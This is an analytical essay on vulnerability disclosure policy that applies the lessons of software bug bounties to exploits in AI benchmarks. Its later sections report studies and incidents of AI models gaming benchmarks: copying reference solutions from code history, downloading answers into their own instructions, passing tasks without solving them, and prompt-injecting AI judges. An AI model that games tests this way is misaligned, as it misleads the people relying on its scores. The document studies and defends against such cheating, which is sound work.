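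Schneier (2025) has "mixed feelings" about the change in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*. A notice that does not give a flaw's severity could worry users needlessly, and Google competes with several of the vendors it names. Willis argues that the notices will not help attackers, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws. His argument is convincing for a single notice but less so for a long list. On 3 November 2026, 30 of the 44 reports still within their deadline concerned Apple's image-handling code, which gives an attacker a good idea of where to look.

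### What each side has to assume

The argument for publishing flaws early is that vendors repair them sooner under public pressure, and that attackers already know about many of them or soon will. If both are true, secrecy mainly keeps users from protecting themselves. Supporters of secrecy assume that most unpublished flaws would stay unknown, and that publication causes more attacks than faster repairs prevent.

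Suppose a few attackers already know about a flaw and carry out ten attacks a day. If the vendor takes 180 days to fix it in secret, there will be 1,800 attacks. If immediate publication cut the repair time to 45 days, there would be 450 attacks at the same rate, so publication would reduce the total only if the daily number stayed below 40.

Setting a deadline for publishing a flaw works better than publishing it immediately or keeping it secret, if vendors respond to the deadline. The prospect of publication speeds up repairs, but the details come out only after most vendors have finished them. People who have not updated by then are still at risk.

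### Do vendors fix flaws sooner?

Project Zero's record suggests that vendors take deadlines seriously. Between February 2015 and July 2025, 1,927 of its reports had a 90-day deadline with a possible extension. Vendors fixed 1,629 of those flaws within 90 days and 238 during the extension. The other 60, about 3%, became public without a fix. The team also reports that one vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years and that another began releasing security updates twice as often. But the team has no comparison group, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons.

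Google Project Zero's public tracker has more recent figures. By 3 November 2026, 46 of that year's reports had passed the 90-day mark. According to the tracker's dates, vendors had fixed 37 of these flaws in time and three more by day 101. The other six were still open, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The overall fix rate of 87% is lower than the long-run 97%, but 46 reports are too few to establish a decline.

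Some vendors hardly need a deadline to fix flaws quickly. FreeType, an open-source project for displaying fonts, fixed each of four flaws within four days. Samsung took 36 to 94 days to fix each of ten flaws, and it fixed seven of them after day 74. Samsung may have been working to the deadline, or its update process may take that long.

Academic researchers have tried to separate the effect of publication from other influences. In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) examined how disclosure affects both vendors' readiness to release patches and attackers' use of the flaws. Two security researchers who later reviewed the debate noted that Arora's group and another team reached opposite conclusions about whether patches promptly follow disclosure.

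The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, replotted figures from Arora's group to compare how long publicly and privately disclosed flaws went unpatched. The figures cover vulnerabilities recorded between 2001 and 2003. The blog presents the comparison as evidence against the popular belief that public disclosure makes vendors patch faster.

Such comparisons are hard to interpret because finders do not choose at random what to publish. A researcher may go public only after a vendor has ignored a private report, so the published group will contain more slow vendors and difficult repairs. Suppose a vendor does nothing for 200 days, the researcher publishes, and a patch follows 20 days later. Publication probably helped, but the flaw counts as a published one that took 220 days to fix. The opposite bias is possible if a vendor agrees to publish because a patch is nearly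 ready. Project Zero avoids most of this problem by applying the same deadline to almost every report, but it therefore lacks a comparison group of reports without a deadline.

### Do attacks increase after publication?

The best-known measurement comes from *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012), a study of zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before it is public. The paper used data from 11 million Windows computers running products from the security company Symantec. One set of records listed the programs people had downloaded since February 2008, whether or not they were known to be malicious at the time.

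The researchers started with publicly disclosed flaws and identified the malicious files that exploited them. They then checked when each file was first downloaded. If that was before the flaw was disclosed, somebody had used the flaw in a zero-day attack.

They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. Most were narrowly targeted. For 15 of the 18 flaws, attacks hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

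After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. In the calculation above, publishing an unfixed flaw is worthwhile only if attacks rise less than fourfold, so almost all of this range would count against publishing.

However, the increase does not measure the effect of publication alone. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, and one file can trigger many detections. Security companies also learn what to look for once a flaw is public. These differences could easily explain a doubling, but probably not a rise of several thousandfold.

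Disclosure may also be a result of an attack's spread rather than its cause, because a spreading attack is more likely to attract attention. One of the flaws used by Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear work, had been exploited on 1.5 million of the computers before it became public. Attackers had also already found all 18 flaws worth using, so the results are weak evidence about an average flaw.

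Attackers may also change their timing when they expect disclosure. In 2011, hackers sent the file used to break into the security company RSA to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public. Bilge and Dumitras suggest that the hackers were trying to use it as much as possible before a patch arrived.

Project Zero argues that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers in the short term. A modern attack usually has to combine several flaws, and the team normally publishes only one. An attacker who can supply the rest could probably have managed without the report. Publication also makes an attack easier to detect, and a patch usually follows soon after a missed deadline. The argument is plausible, but the team designed the policy itself and gives no attack counts to support its claim.

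### Would somebody else have found the flaw?

Keeping a flaw secret is safest when nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies from 2017 reached quite different estimates of how likely others are to find the same flaw independently.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris collected records of 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all rated high or critical. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second, separate party reported it or received credit for it.

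| Software | Vulnerabilities | Found again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The number of rediscoveries counted depends on how well projects keep their records. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years before two groups found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one. Mistakes can also inflate the count. In an earlier version of the study, Herr and colleagues counted some automatically generated duplicates in Chrome's records as rediscoveries. After they rechecked the data, the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three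 percentage points.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained rare data from a private group of vulnerability researchers on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year, and fewer than 1% within 90 days. Over the full 14 years, the share was 40%.

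The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter of them lasted less than 18 months, even though the annual rediscovery rate was only 5.7%. One likely reason for the low rate is that flaws that others find tend to be found early, and a collection built up over many years contains a large share of older flaws that have already survived the riskiest period.

The two studies differ most over short periods. At three months, Herr and colleagues found rediscovery rates of 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. If a researcher kept 100 flaws secret for 90 days, other people would find about one at RAND's rate and about 10 to 20 at the rates Herr and colleagues found.

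Much of the gap comes from which flaws each study counted. Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to vendors. Many of those people use similar tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it crashes, so they tend to find the same flaws. RAND's flaws came from specialists who wanted working exploits. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such specialists look for different flaws than people who intend to publish, and use different methods.

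The studies also counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted any flaw that two parties found independently, even if one was the vendor, while RAND counted privately held flaws that became public. RAND's sample is also much smaller. Herr and colleagues note that it has reliable dates for only about 127 flaws, or nine a year.

Neither method can detect an attacker who finds a flaw and keeps it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of government secrecy worry most about this case. People also have little reason to report a flaw again after a patch appears, so the records used by Herr and colleagues may produce figures that are too low even for the kinds of flaws they studied.

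The higher rates are probably the better guide for a flaw that anyone could find with a common tool. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, support this. Researchers rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one level below. RAND's rate may suit a flaw that took a skilled specialist months to find. Both studies predate today's AI tools for finding flaws. If many people run the same model on the same code, rediscovery should become more common.

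A secret flaw can also get out by theft, even when the rediscovery rate is low. A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency, and one of the flaws they revealed made the WannaCry worm of 2017 possible.

### Why a quiet fix seldom stays quiet

A vendor that quietly fixes a flaw to avoid the dispute still reveals where the flaw was. Suppose a program reads the size recorded in a picture file and copies that many bytes into a fixed-size space in memory. If the recorded size is too large, the program overwrites other data. The fix is a single line that rejects sizes above the limit. Anyone who compares the old code with the new will see the added line and know what the old version failed to check.

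Project Zero considers a public source code patch "usually equivalent to a public disclosure", even if the vendor does not label it as a security fix. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the source code before and after the patch, or by comparing the compiled programs if they don't have the source. The team has seen attackers quickly work out the full details of a flaw even when both the vendor and the finder kept quiet.

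An administrator who looks after hundreds of programs cannot take each update apart to see whether it is urgent, but an attacker needs to study only a few promising ones. Withholding details of a flaw therefore tends to leave defenders less well informed than attackers, which is one of the team's reasons for publishing details 30 days after a fix.

The people at risk are those who update late, often for understandable reasons. Bilge and Dumitras cite research showing that a typical Windows user had to manage 14 separate update systems, and that more than 10% of security patches had bugs of their own. Other users are waiting for a manufacturer to deliver the fix. Project Zero's tracker listed 57 fixes for flaws reported in 2026, but only 11 had a date for when the fix reached a user's device.

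Sometimes a fix goes unannounced because even the programmer does not know about it. Ablon and Bogart describe flaws that disappeared when developers rewrote the code for other reasons. Nobody had recognised the flaws as security problems, so nobody warned the users of older versions, where the exploits still worked. The old SWE-bench containers caused a similar problem, although the maintainers had announced that repair.

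The time late updaters have depends on how quickly attackers work. Bilge and Dumitras studied flaws that were disclosed between 2008 and 2011 and later used by attackers, and found exploits for 42% of them within 30 days of disclosure. In RAND's data, specialists took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a usable flaw, and built almost a third of the exploits within a week. In 2004, somebody released the Witty worm less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was disclosed. These figures predate AI agents that can read a patch and write code. The delay is probably shorter now, which makes a silent patch riskier for anyone who doesn't install it at once.

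### Which published flaws do attackers use?

Attackers exploit few published flaws. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that researchers and vendors had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November 2026. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase since 2025 to AI, and found that the share exploited by attackers had stayed near 1.4%.

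If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same, the number they exploit rises with the total. At 1.4%, 100,000 recorded flaws would include about 1,400 exploited ones, roughly twice as many as the year before. The final figure for 2026 may be higher, because the share includes only flaws with detected attacks and attackers have had little time to use the newest ones.

Whether attackers use a published flaw seems to depend heavily on how much work it takes to exploit. Project Zero has observed that attackers who rely on published flaws prefer those that need little further work, such as mistakes in a program's logic. Others wait until a complete and reliable exploit leaks, which usually happens after somebody detects a targeted attack. A serious flaw may go unused if exploiting it would take weeks and an easier one is available.

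The number of potential victims matters too. Most of the 18 flaws that Bilge and Dumitras identified were in Microsoft or Adobe products, which ran on a large share of the world's computers. Their study covered only Windows computers, so they could not have found attacks on other systems. They also believe attackers reused exploits that had already worked, which would help explain why the number of malicious files using these flaws rose sharply after disclosure.

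The contents of a published report partly determine how much it helps attackers. Project Zero includes sample code that demonstrates each flaw, and argues that defenders need it to test their patches and detect attacks. An attacker would almost always still have to do substantial work to turn that code into a usable attack, but the team acknowledges that criminals may be able to reuse a complete chain of exploits quickly.

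## Can bug bounties and audits find exploits before entrants use them?

A disclosure deadline helps only after somebody has found a flaw and decided to report it. Many software vendors encourage both through bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. AI platforms could do the same, or have an AI agent attack a benchmark before any entrant does.

### How a bug bounty works

The organisation running a bounty first publishes rules that set the scope, meaning the products and types of flaw people may investigate. The rules also give permission to test, which researchers need because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in many countries. Organisations often promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

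A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor. The vendor's staff try to reproduce it and, if it is real, pay a reward that usually depends on its severity. Usually only the first person to report a flaw is paid. The vendor expects the researcher to keep the flaw secret until it is fixed.

Netscape started one of the first bug bounties in 1995. Today many organisations use a company such as HackerOne to receive reports and handle payments. Some programmes offer no money, and researchers take part for the reputation.

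### What bounties find and cost

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome reports, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox reports, or $3,000 each. The reports accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers estimated that bounties were between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts. That comparison depends on how much time staff spend checking reports, which has since risen sharply.

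Bug bounties usually find flaws fastest in the first weeks after launch. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of launch and then declined roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. By that formula, weekly discoveries fall to about 40% of their first-week level by week 10 and about 20% after a year. Each researcher finds only a limited number of flaws in a product, and many move on to newer programmes, so an older programme has to keep attracting new researchers.

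Outsiders also find different flaws than staff do. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compared 25,358 reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Google's staff most often reported code that used memory outside its allotted space, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory the program had already released.

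Neither group necessarily finds the flaws attackers would use. All 37 Chromium flaws that attackers were known to have exploited affected the stable release, the version most people use, while 79% of the flaws outsiders reported did. Thirty-seven cases are too few for firm conclusions, but an AI platform could have the same problem if it paid for flaws that no entrant would bother to exploit.

### What duplicate reports show

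Duplicate reports give another measure of independent rediscovery. Atefi and colleagues counted 18 duplicates for every 100 original reports on Chromium and 26 for every 100 on Firefox. The share of flaws found again was lower, at 4% to 12% depending on the browser and version, partly because some flaws had several duplicates. Published rates vary even for the same data. For Finifter and colleagues' study of Chrome, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, gives 2.25%, while Atefi and colleagues give 4.6%.

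Rediscovery was most likely in the first few days after a report and then continued at a low rate for a long time. Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others may stay hidden for years.

One argument is that the value of a report depends on whether an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. If nobody else would have found it, fixing it achieves little, and the patch may even draw attention to it. Rediscovery may be common on AI benchmarks. Several models found the same loopholes in CVE-Bench, for example, so an early report would have been very valuable.

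### curl and the flood of AI-written reports

AI tools have made it much easier to write a bug report than to check one. During 2025, the bug bounty for curl, an open-source data transfer program with billions of installations, drew a growing number of worthless AI-written reports. In the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), who leads curl, shows one that described a crash in a function that did not exist.

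LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that Stenberg first asked bug reporters to say whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026.

The number of reports kept rising even without rewards. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, but the worthless ones had almost disappeared. About 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, as in 2024, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI use. Ending the payments may have driven away people hoping for easy money. But AI tools were improving at the same time, and maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so the tools probably explain much of the change.

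Accurate reports take longer to check than obvious nonsense. According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days of work, although the fix is usually quick. In October, curl received about ten reports a day for several days. If each takes three hours, that is 30 hours of work a day, or nearly four people working full time. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, counted 13 confirmed vulnerabilities that curl had not yet dealt with publicly.

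Two days later, curl began sending flaws of low or medium severity to a public page, where anyone can help assess and fix them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Only flaws rated at least "high" still qualify for private handling, and more than 90% of reports in recent years had fallen below that level.

Large AI scans add to the queue of reports that maintainers have to check. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that curl's team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the change suggested in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. curl had asked for the scan, and Stenberg thought other people with similar tools would probably have found the same problems. A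 slow queue is dangerous because attackers can run those tools while maintainers are still checking reports.

### Would a bounty suit an AI platform?

An AI platform could avoid part of curl's problem, because a benchmark exploit is easy to demonstrate. The platform could require each report to include a program that gets a high score without doing the tasks, and run it on a private copy of the harness. If the score is low, nobody needs to read the report. Reviewers would still have to judge cases like Parameter Golf's n-gram cache, where people disagreed about whether the high score was genuine.

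Setting the reward is harder, since an entrant can also profit by using the exploit. In the earlier example of two rivals competing for a prize of 100, an entrant that uses the exploit alone expects 70 after allowing for the penalty, compared with 50 if both are honest. An entrant that reports the exploit before anyone uses it expects 50 plus the bounty, so the bounty must exceed 20.

The required bounty falls if the rival may find the same exploit, because each expects only 30 if both use it. If there is a 25% chance that the rival finds and uses it, keeping quiet and using the exploit is worth 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60, so a bounty above 10 is enough to make reporting the better choice. At a 50% chance, using it is worth 50, and even a tiny bounty is enough. Bounties are therefore cheapest for the exploits that others are most likely to find, provided the platform fixes them quickly.

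For a contest with a $60,000 prize, a 20% bounty would be $12,000, four times the average Firefox reward in Finifter and colleagues' study. The top place on a major leaderboard may be worth far more to a company that uses it in advertising, and a university group running a benchmark could hardly match that. There also seems to be little record of benchmark organizers paying for exploit reports, so real entrants may behave differently from those in the example.

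People who have not entered are easier to attract because they have no rank to gain, but they could sell the exploit to an entrant. Herr and colleagues note that in software, malicious buyers almost always offer more than the vendor. An entrant in the example would pay up to 20 for the exploit, so the platform would have to match that price if such buyers existed.

It can help to offer the bounty before the platform's leaderboard opens, when nobody can yet use an exploit to gain a rank, although a finder might still save it for later. An early bounty would also make use of the burst of discoveries that Maillart and colleagues found after a launch.

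A bug bounty for a voting arena would need especially careful rules, because testing an attack on the live site can distort the ranking. Zhao and colleagues avoided this in their experiment on Chatbot Arena by submitting only ties. A bounty could offer a copy of the site for testing, or limit what researchers may do on the live one.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, with standard report forms, legal protection for outside researchers, and a way to pass reports to every organisation that a flaw may affect. The proposal concerns AI systems rather than benchmarks, but passing reports on in this way would also suit flaws that several benchmarks share. Warnings are not always enough, however. SWE-bench Pro's public containers still leaked fixes months after somebody had told its maintainers.

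### Auditing a benchmark with an AI agent

Platforms can also look for exploits themselves. In May 2026, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* introduced BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent works out how the benchmark runs and scores an entry, looks for flaws, then writes and tests an exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run, since a submitter who could alter the benchmark would not need a flaw.

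BenchJack looks for eight classes of flaw, which the researchers drew from past cases.

| Flaw class | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solutions |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the agent as code |
| Prompt injection | An answer can give instructions to an AI judge |
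| Weak string matching | Wrong answers can contain the words the grader looks for |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results the agent could have changed |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it does not need |

The fixes in SWE-bench's code history are an example of shipped answers, and τ-bench passing a program that does nothing is an example of a logic gap. The researchers turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. One check is to run an agent that gives only empty answers and see whether it passes anything, which would have exposed the τ-bench flaw.

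BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. On nine of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, its exploits achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The scores are stronger evidence than the number of flaws, because some flaws cannot be exploited on their own. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and a single benchmark-wide flaw could be enough for a near-perfect score.

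The audit shows what is possible but doesn't show what models do in ordinary runs. It also covers only the code, so an audit of Arena's software would not reveal that a developer had tested 27 private versions and published the best result.

### How many tasks can a model cheat on unaided?

BenchJack could read the grader's code, which a model taking a test normally cannot do. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested models without that access. The researchers gave three leading models 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that use the command line, and told them to pass each task without solving it.

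The models cheated successfully on 323 tasks, or 16%. An AI judge separated cheating from genuine solutions, and people who checked the first 49 of these tasks found no errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they cheated successfully on 13 of 89 tasks.

This is much lower than BenchJack's near-perfect result on Terminal-Bench. BenchJack looked for a flaw in the shared harness that could be exploited on almost every task, while Zhong and colleagues' models had to find a shortcut for each task without seeing how it was graded. The lower figure is a better guide to what a model could do unaided, although models not told to cheat would probably cheat less often. BenchJack's result shows what could happen if somebody published one good exploit.

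### Do the repairs hold?

The BenchJack team had a coding agent repair each of the ten benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when the team ran BenchJack again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On the repaired SWE-bench Verified, a new exploit passed 400 of 500 tasks.

Repairs held mainly when the grader read its results from a place the agent could not control. If the agent can alter the grader's environment, blocking one exploit leaves others open, and the benchmark needs a new design. On the four better-designed benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), up to three rounds of attack and repair cut the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. A stronger attacker might still find exploits in those two.

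Repairs can also make a test reject honest work. Zhong and colleagues therefore used three AI agents. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the grader to block it, and a solver tries to do the task honestly. If the solver fails, the system discards the repair and the fixer tries again.

They tried this on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash for all three roles. They then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack the repaired tasks. The repairs lowered its success rate from 39% to 17% when it had to find its own exploits, but only from 50% to 39% when it received descriptions of exploits that people had found. The repairs evidently worked better against the kind of exploit an AI model finds.

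The repaired tests also accepted fewer honest attempts, 65% instead of 76%. In one task, debugging a statistical model, a new check rejected solutions that changed the formula in a legitimate way. Some attempts that failed after the repairs may have used shortcuts, so the share of legitimate solutions wrongly rejected could be smaller than the 11-point drop. Still, a drop of that size could change a ranking if it affects some models more than others.

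The results were more extreme on KernelBench, which tests whether AI can write fast code for graphics chips. Repairs cut the success rate of known exploits from 62% to zero. But the researchers had used one stored solution instead of a solver agent, and the repaired grader rejected every honest program in the final test. After they relaxed two of the defences, the grader accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest programs and still blocked every attack. They ran these tests on one task because all the tasks share a grader.

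Better grading cannot stop a dishonest submitter who controls the harness and gives an agent the answers. Zhong and colleagues exclude this problem from their study. A platform has to deal with it in other ways, such as running the entries itself.

### Who else could use the tools?

An audit tool is also useful to anyone who wants an exploit. The BenchJack team acknowledges that people could use its tool to cheat on public leaderboards or to look for ways into the computers that run them, but says maintainers can use it to repair their benchmarks first and expects the overall effect to be positive. This argument is convincing for benchmarks that are easy to repair, but less so for SWE-bench Verified, where the first round of repairs left most tasks open to a new exploit.

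Zhong and colleagues released 3,632 records of successful cheating along with their tool. They consider the risk low because they used only publicly available models and added little to what attackers could already do. But their results suggest that the tool can find exploits that a simpler attack misses. On one KernelBench task, hackers that could read the grader's code found an exploit twice, while none of the 49 attempts without that access found it.

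The code of many benchmarks is public, so a determined entrant could give a model the same access an auditor has. A published audit tool saves that entrant the work of building one. Maintainers can reduce the risk by running the audit before the leaderboard opens, when they can still redesign the test without withdrawing anyone's score.

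## Should a platform publish an exploit or fix it quietly?

A platform that learns of an exploit should usually fix it first, warn similar benchmarks privately, and publish the flaw soon afterwards with corrected scores. If many entrants already use the exploit, the platform should publish at once, because secrecy would achieve little. Nobody has compared these policies in a controlled test, so this advice is based on a simple calculation and a few incidents.

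### How a leaderboard differs from software

A leaderboard that runs its own scorer has only one copy to repair, whereas a software vendor has to wait for every customer to install a fix. Every later entry goes through the repaired scorer, so a description of the old flaw can't help anyone cheat on that leaderboard.

A leaderboard shows results from before and after a fix in the same column, and the earlier ones stay wrong until somebody rescores them. Software doesn't have this problem, since nobody needs to recalculate what a computer did before its last update.

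Sibling benchmarks, which share code, tasks or a design, may have the same flaw, much like the customers who update late. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Poolside, found that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating through leaked code history or web searches for the solutions.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a leaderboard receives 100 entries a month, and 2% of them use an exploit that the maintainer has just discovered. If the maintainer says nothing, nobody presses for a repair, so it takes three months, and 6 of the 300 entries in that time use the exploit. If the maintainer publishes the flaw immediately, 20% of entries use it, but the repair takes only a week, so about 5 of the roughly 23 entries in that time use the exploit.

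Suppose ten sibling benchmarks have the same flaw and each receives 20 entries a month. Their maintainers take a year to find the flaw if the original maintainer stays silent, but a month to fix it if they learn of it publicly or privately. The table shows the number of tainted entries, assuming that the original maintainer still takes three months to fix its own benchmark when it gives private notice.

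| Policy | Main leaderboard | Ten siblings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 6 | 48 | 54 |
| Immediate publication | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Private notice | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Private notice does best because the siblings fix the flaw quickly while few entrants know about it. The figures are invented, so the assumptions behind them matter more than the totals.

### When the answer changes

Publication makes the exploit ten times as common in this example, so it is better than silence only if it also makes repairs more than ten times as fast. On the main leaderboard, the repair takes a week after publication and three months under silence. That is 13 times as fast, so publication is narrowly better. If the repair took two weeks after publication, about 9 entries would be tainted, and silence would be better.

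A week may well be too short to make a repair that works. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) describe three repairs at Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They found that a patch could block the recorded exploit but leave agents another route to the same hidden information. They therefore replay the old exploit on the patched task, let agents attempt the task afresh, and check the new passes by the original standard. A maintainer who skips the fresh attempts may publish a flaw that agents can still exploit.

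Private notice works only if the sibling platforms act on it. Each month of delay taints 4 more entries, so a ten-month delay taints as many entries as immediate publication would have. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers, for example, left the code-history leak open for months after a warning.

The most doubtful assumption is that only 2% of entrants use an unpublished exploit, because AI models can find some flaws without help. Luo and colleagues compared models on SWE-bench Pro tasks that all of them had passed. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had cheated on 24% of these tasks and its later Fable 5 on 73%, mostly by finding the reference solution in the code history. Almost any entry from such a model would be tainted, whatever the maintainer published. If 20% of entries used the exploit under every policy, silence would taint 540 entries, private notice 100 and immediate publication 45.

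The newest models in the study cheated much less (11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), though the test conditions also differed. A maintainer can search its logs to estimate the cheating rate on its own benchmark before deciding whether keeping an exploit secret would help.

### Correcting old scores

The calculation counts entries tainted before the fix but leaves out what happens to them afterwards. If the maintainer stays silent, the tainted entries usually keep their rankings, and readers have no reason to doubt them.

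How to correct an old score depends on the flaw. If the scorer judged the work wrongly, the maintainer can run a repaired scorer over the saved records. If an agent copied the answer, the saved work is correct and will pass again, so the maintainer has to set the result to zero or rerun the task with the exploit blocked. Setting the result to zero avoids a rerun but can understate the agent's ability. On Cybench, for example, Opus 4.8 could evidently solve many of the puzzles it had cheated on.

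*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) shows how much a maintainer can correct from saved records and how rarely the published numbers change. The errors were accidental, but they produced the same kind of wrong score as an exploit. One affected the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which ran τ-bench Airline with two kinds of agent software. The scorer graded only conversations that had formally ended, and HAL's general-purpose agent often stopped without triggering that ending. The scorer therefore graded only 51% of this agent's conversations, and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures.

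Liu graded the missing conversations from HAL's records without rerunning any agent. On tasks that involved the airline's database, the agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap with software written specially for the benchmark.

Liu reported this and two other errors on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers confirmed all three and added notices to the leaderboard within five weeks, but they had not changed the scores as of 3 November. A notice on the leaderboard does not reach people who have already downloaded the data or copied a score into a paper. Liu suggests that maintainers also list known errors in the data files.

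When the maintainers of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, repaired the scorer for its banking tasks, they warned that old and new scores were not comparable and published the scores from before and after the repair. The repair reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Without the published comparison, readers would have had no explanation for the new rankings.

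Rescoring can also create errors. τ²-bench's rescoring command misread the type of four saved files from its telecom test and rebuilt the test environment without tools that the simulated customers had used. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command didn't raise an error. Readers could easily spot a drop that large if a maintainer published both the old and new scores.

### What Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench published

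Terminal-Bench named the entrants involved when it announced stricter rules for version 2.0. It also gave the explanations that some of them had offered.

| Entrant | What happened | Entrant's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1, from OpenBlock | Changed the time limits in version 1.0 | Said it had not known this was cheating | Submitted again |
| OB-1, from OpenBlock | Stored encrypted solutions in its agent | Apologised publicly | Lost its place |
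| Pilot, from QuantFlow | Uploaded the test files with its agent | Called it an accident | Lost its place, with an invitation to resubmit |
| ForgeCode | Its agent downloaded solutions and wrote them into its own instructions | None given | Zero for the affected runs |

The outcomes mostly follow the team's distinction between cheating by the submitter and reward hacking by the model. ForgeCode kept its other results, apparently because its agent had found the solutions online. The case is borderline because ForgeCode had designed the agent to start by writing that instruction file.

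Under the new rules, entrants must supply a full record of every passing run. An AI judge reads the records, and a run that involved reward hacking scores zero. If the submitter cheated, the whole submission is removed. Entrants can challenge a finding, and the team promised to release the judge so that entrants could check their runs before uploading them. There seems to be no public count of cheating before and after the change, so it is hard to say how well the rules work.

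SWE-bench published a script that detects copied solutions. It removes comments from the code and then checks whether a submission's answer contains every part of the original fix word for word. Honest answers will sometimes match, because a small bug may have only one obvious fix. On SWE-bench Verified, excluding one outlier, an average of 6.7% of a submission's answers matched, and no submission exceeded 13%. The maintainers decided to ask for an explanation when more than 20% of a submission's answers matched.

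The outlier was a submission called Honeycomb, with a match rate of 78.7%. Its file contained 2,236 answers for the full SWE-bench test instead of the 500 for SWE-bench Verified. Of the 500 answers that counted, 16 matched, or about 3%. The other 1,736 probably included reference solutions by mistake. The check's only alarm therefore came from a filing error, and a platform that removed flagged entries automatically would have punished an entrant whose score was sound.

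Entrants who know the threshold can stay below it by copying fewer answers or rewording them. The check might also miss a model that copies without its developer's knowledge. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, IQuest-Coder-V1 copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the code history. That is about 100 of 500 tasks, so the check would have flagged the model only if most of the copies were word for word.

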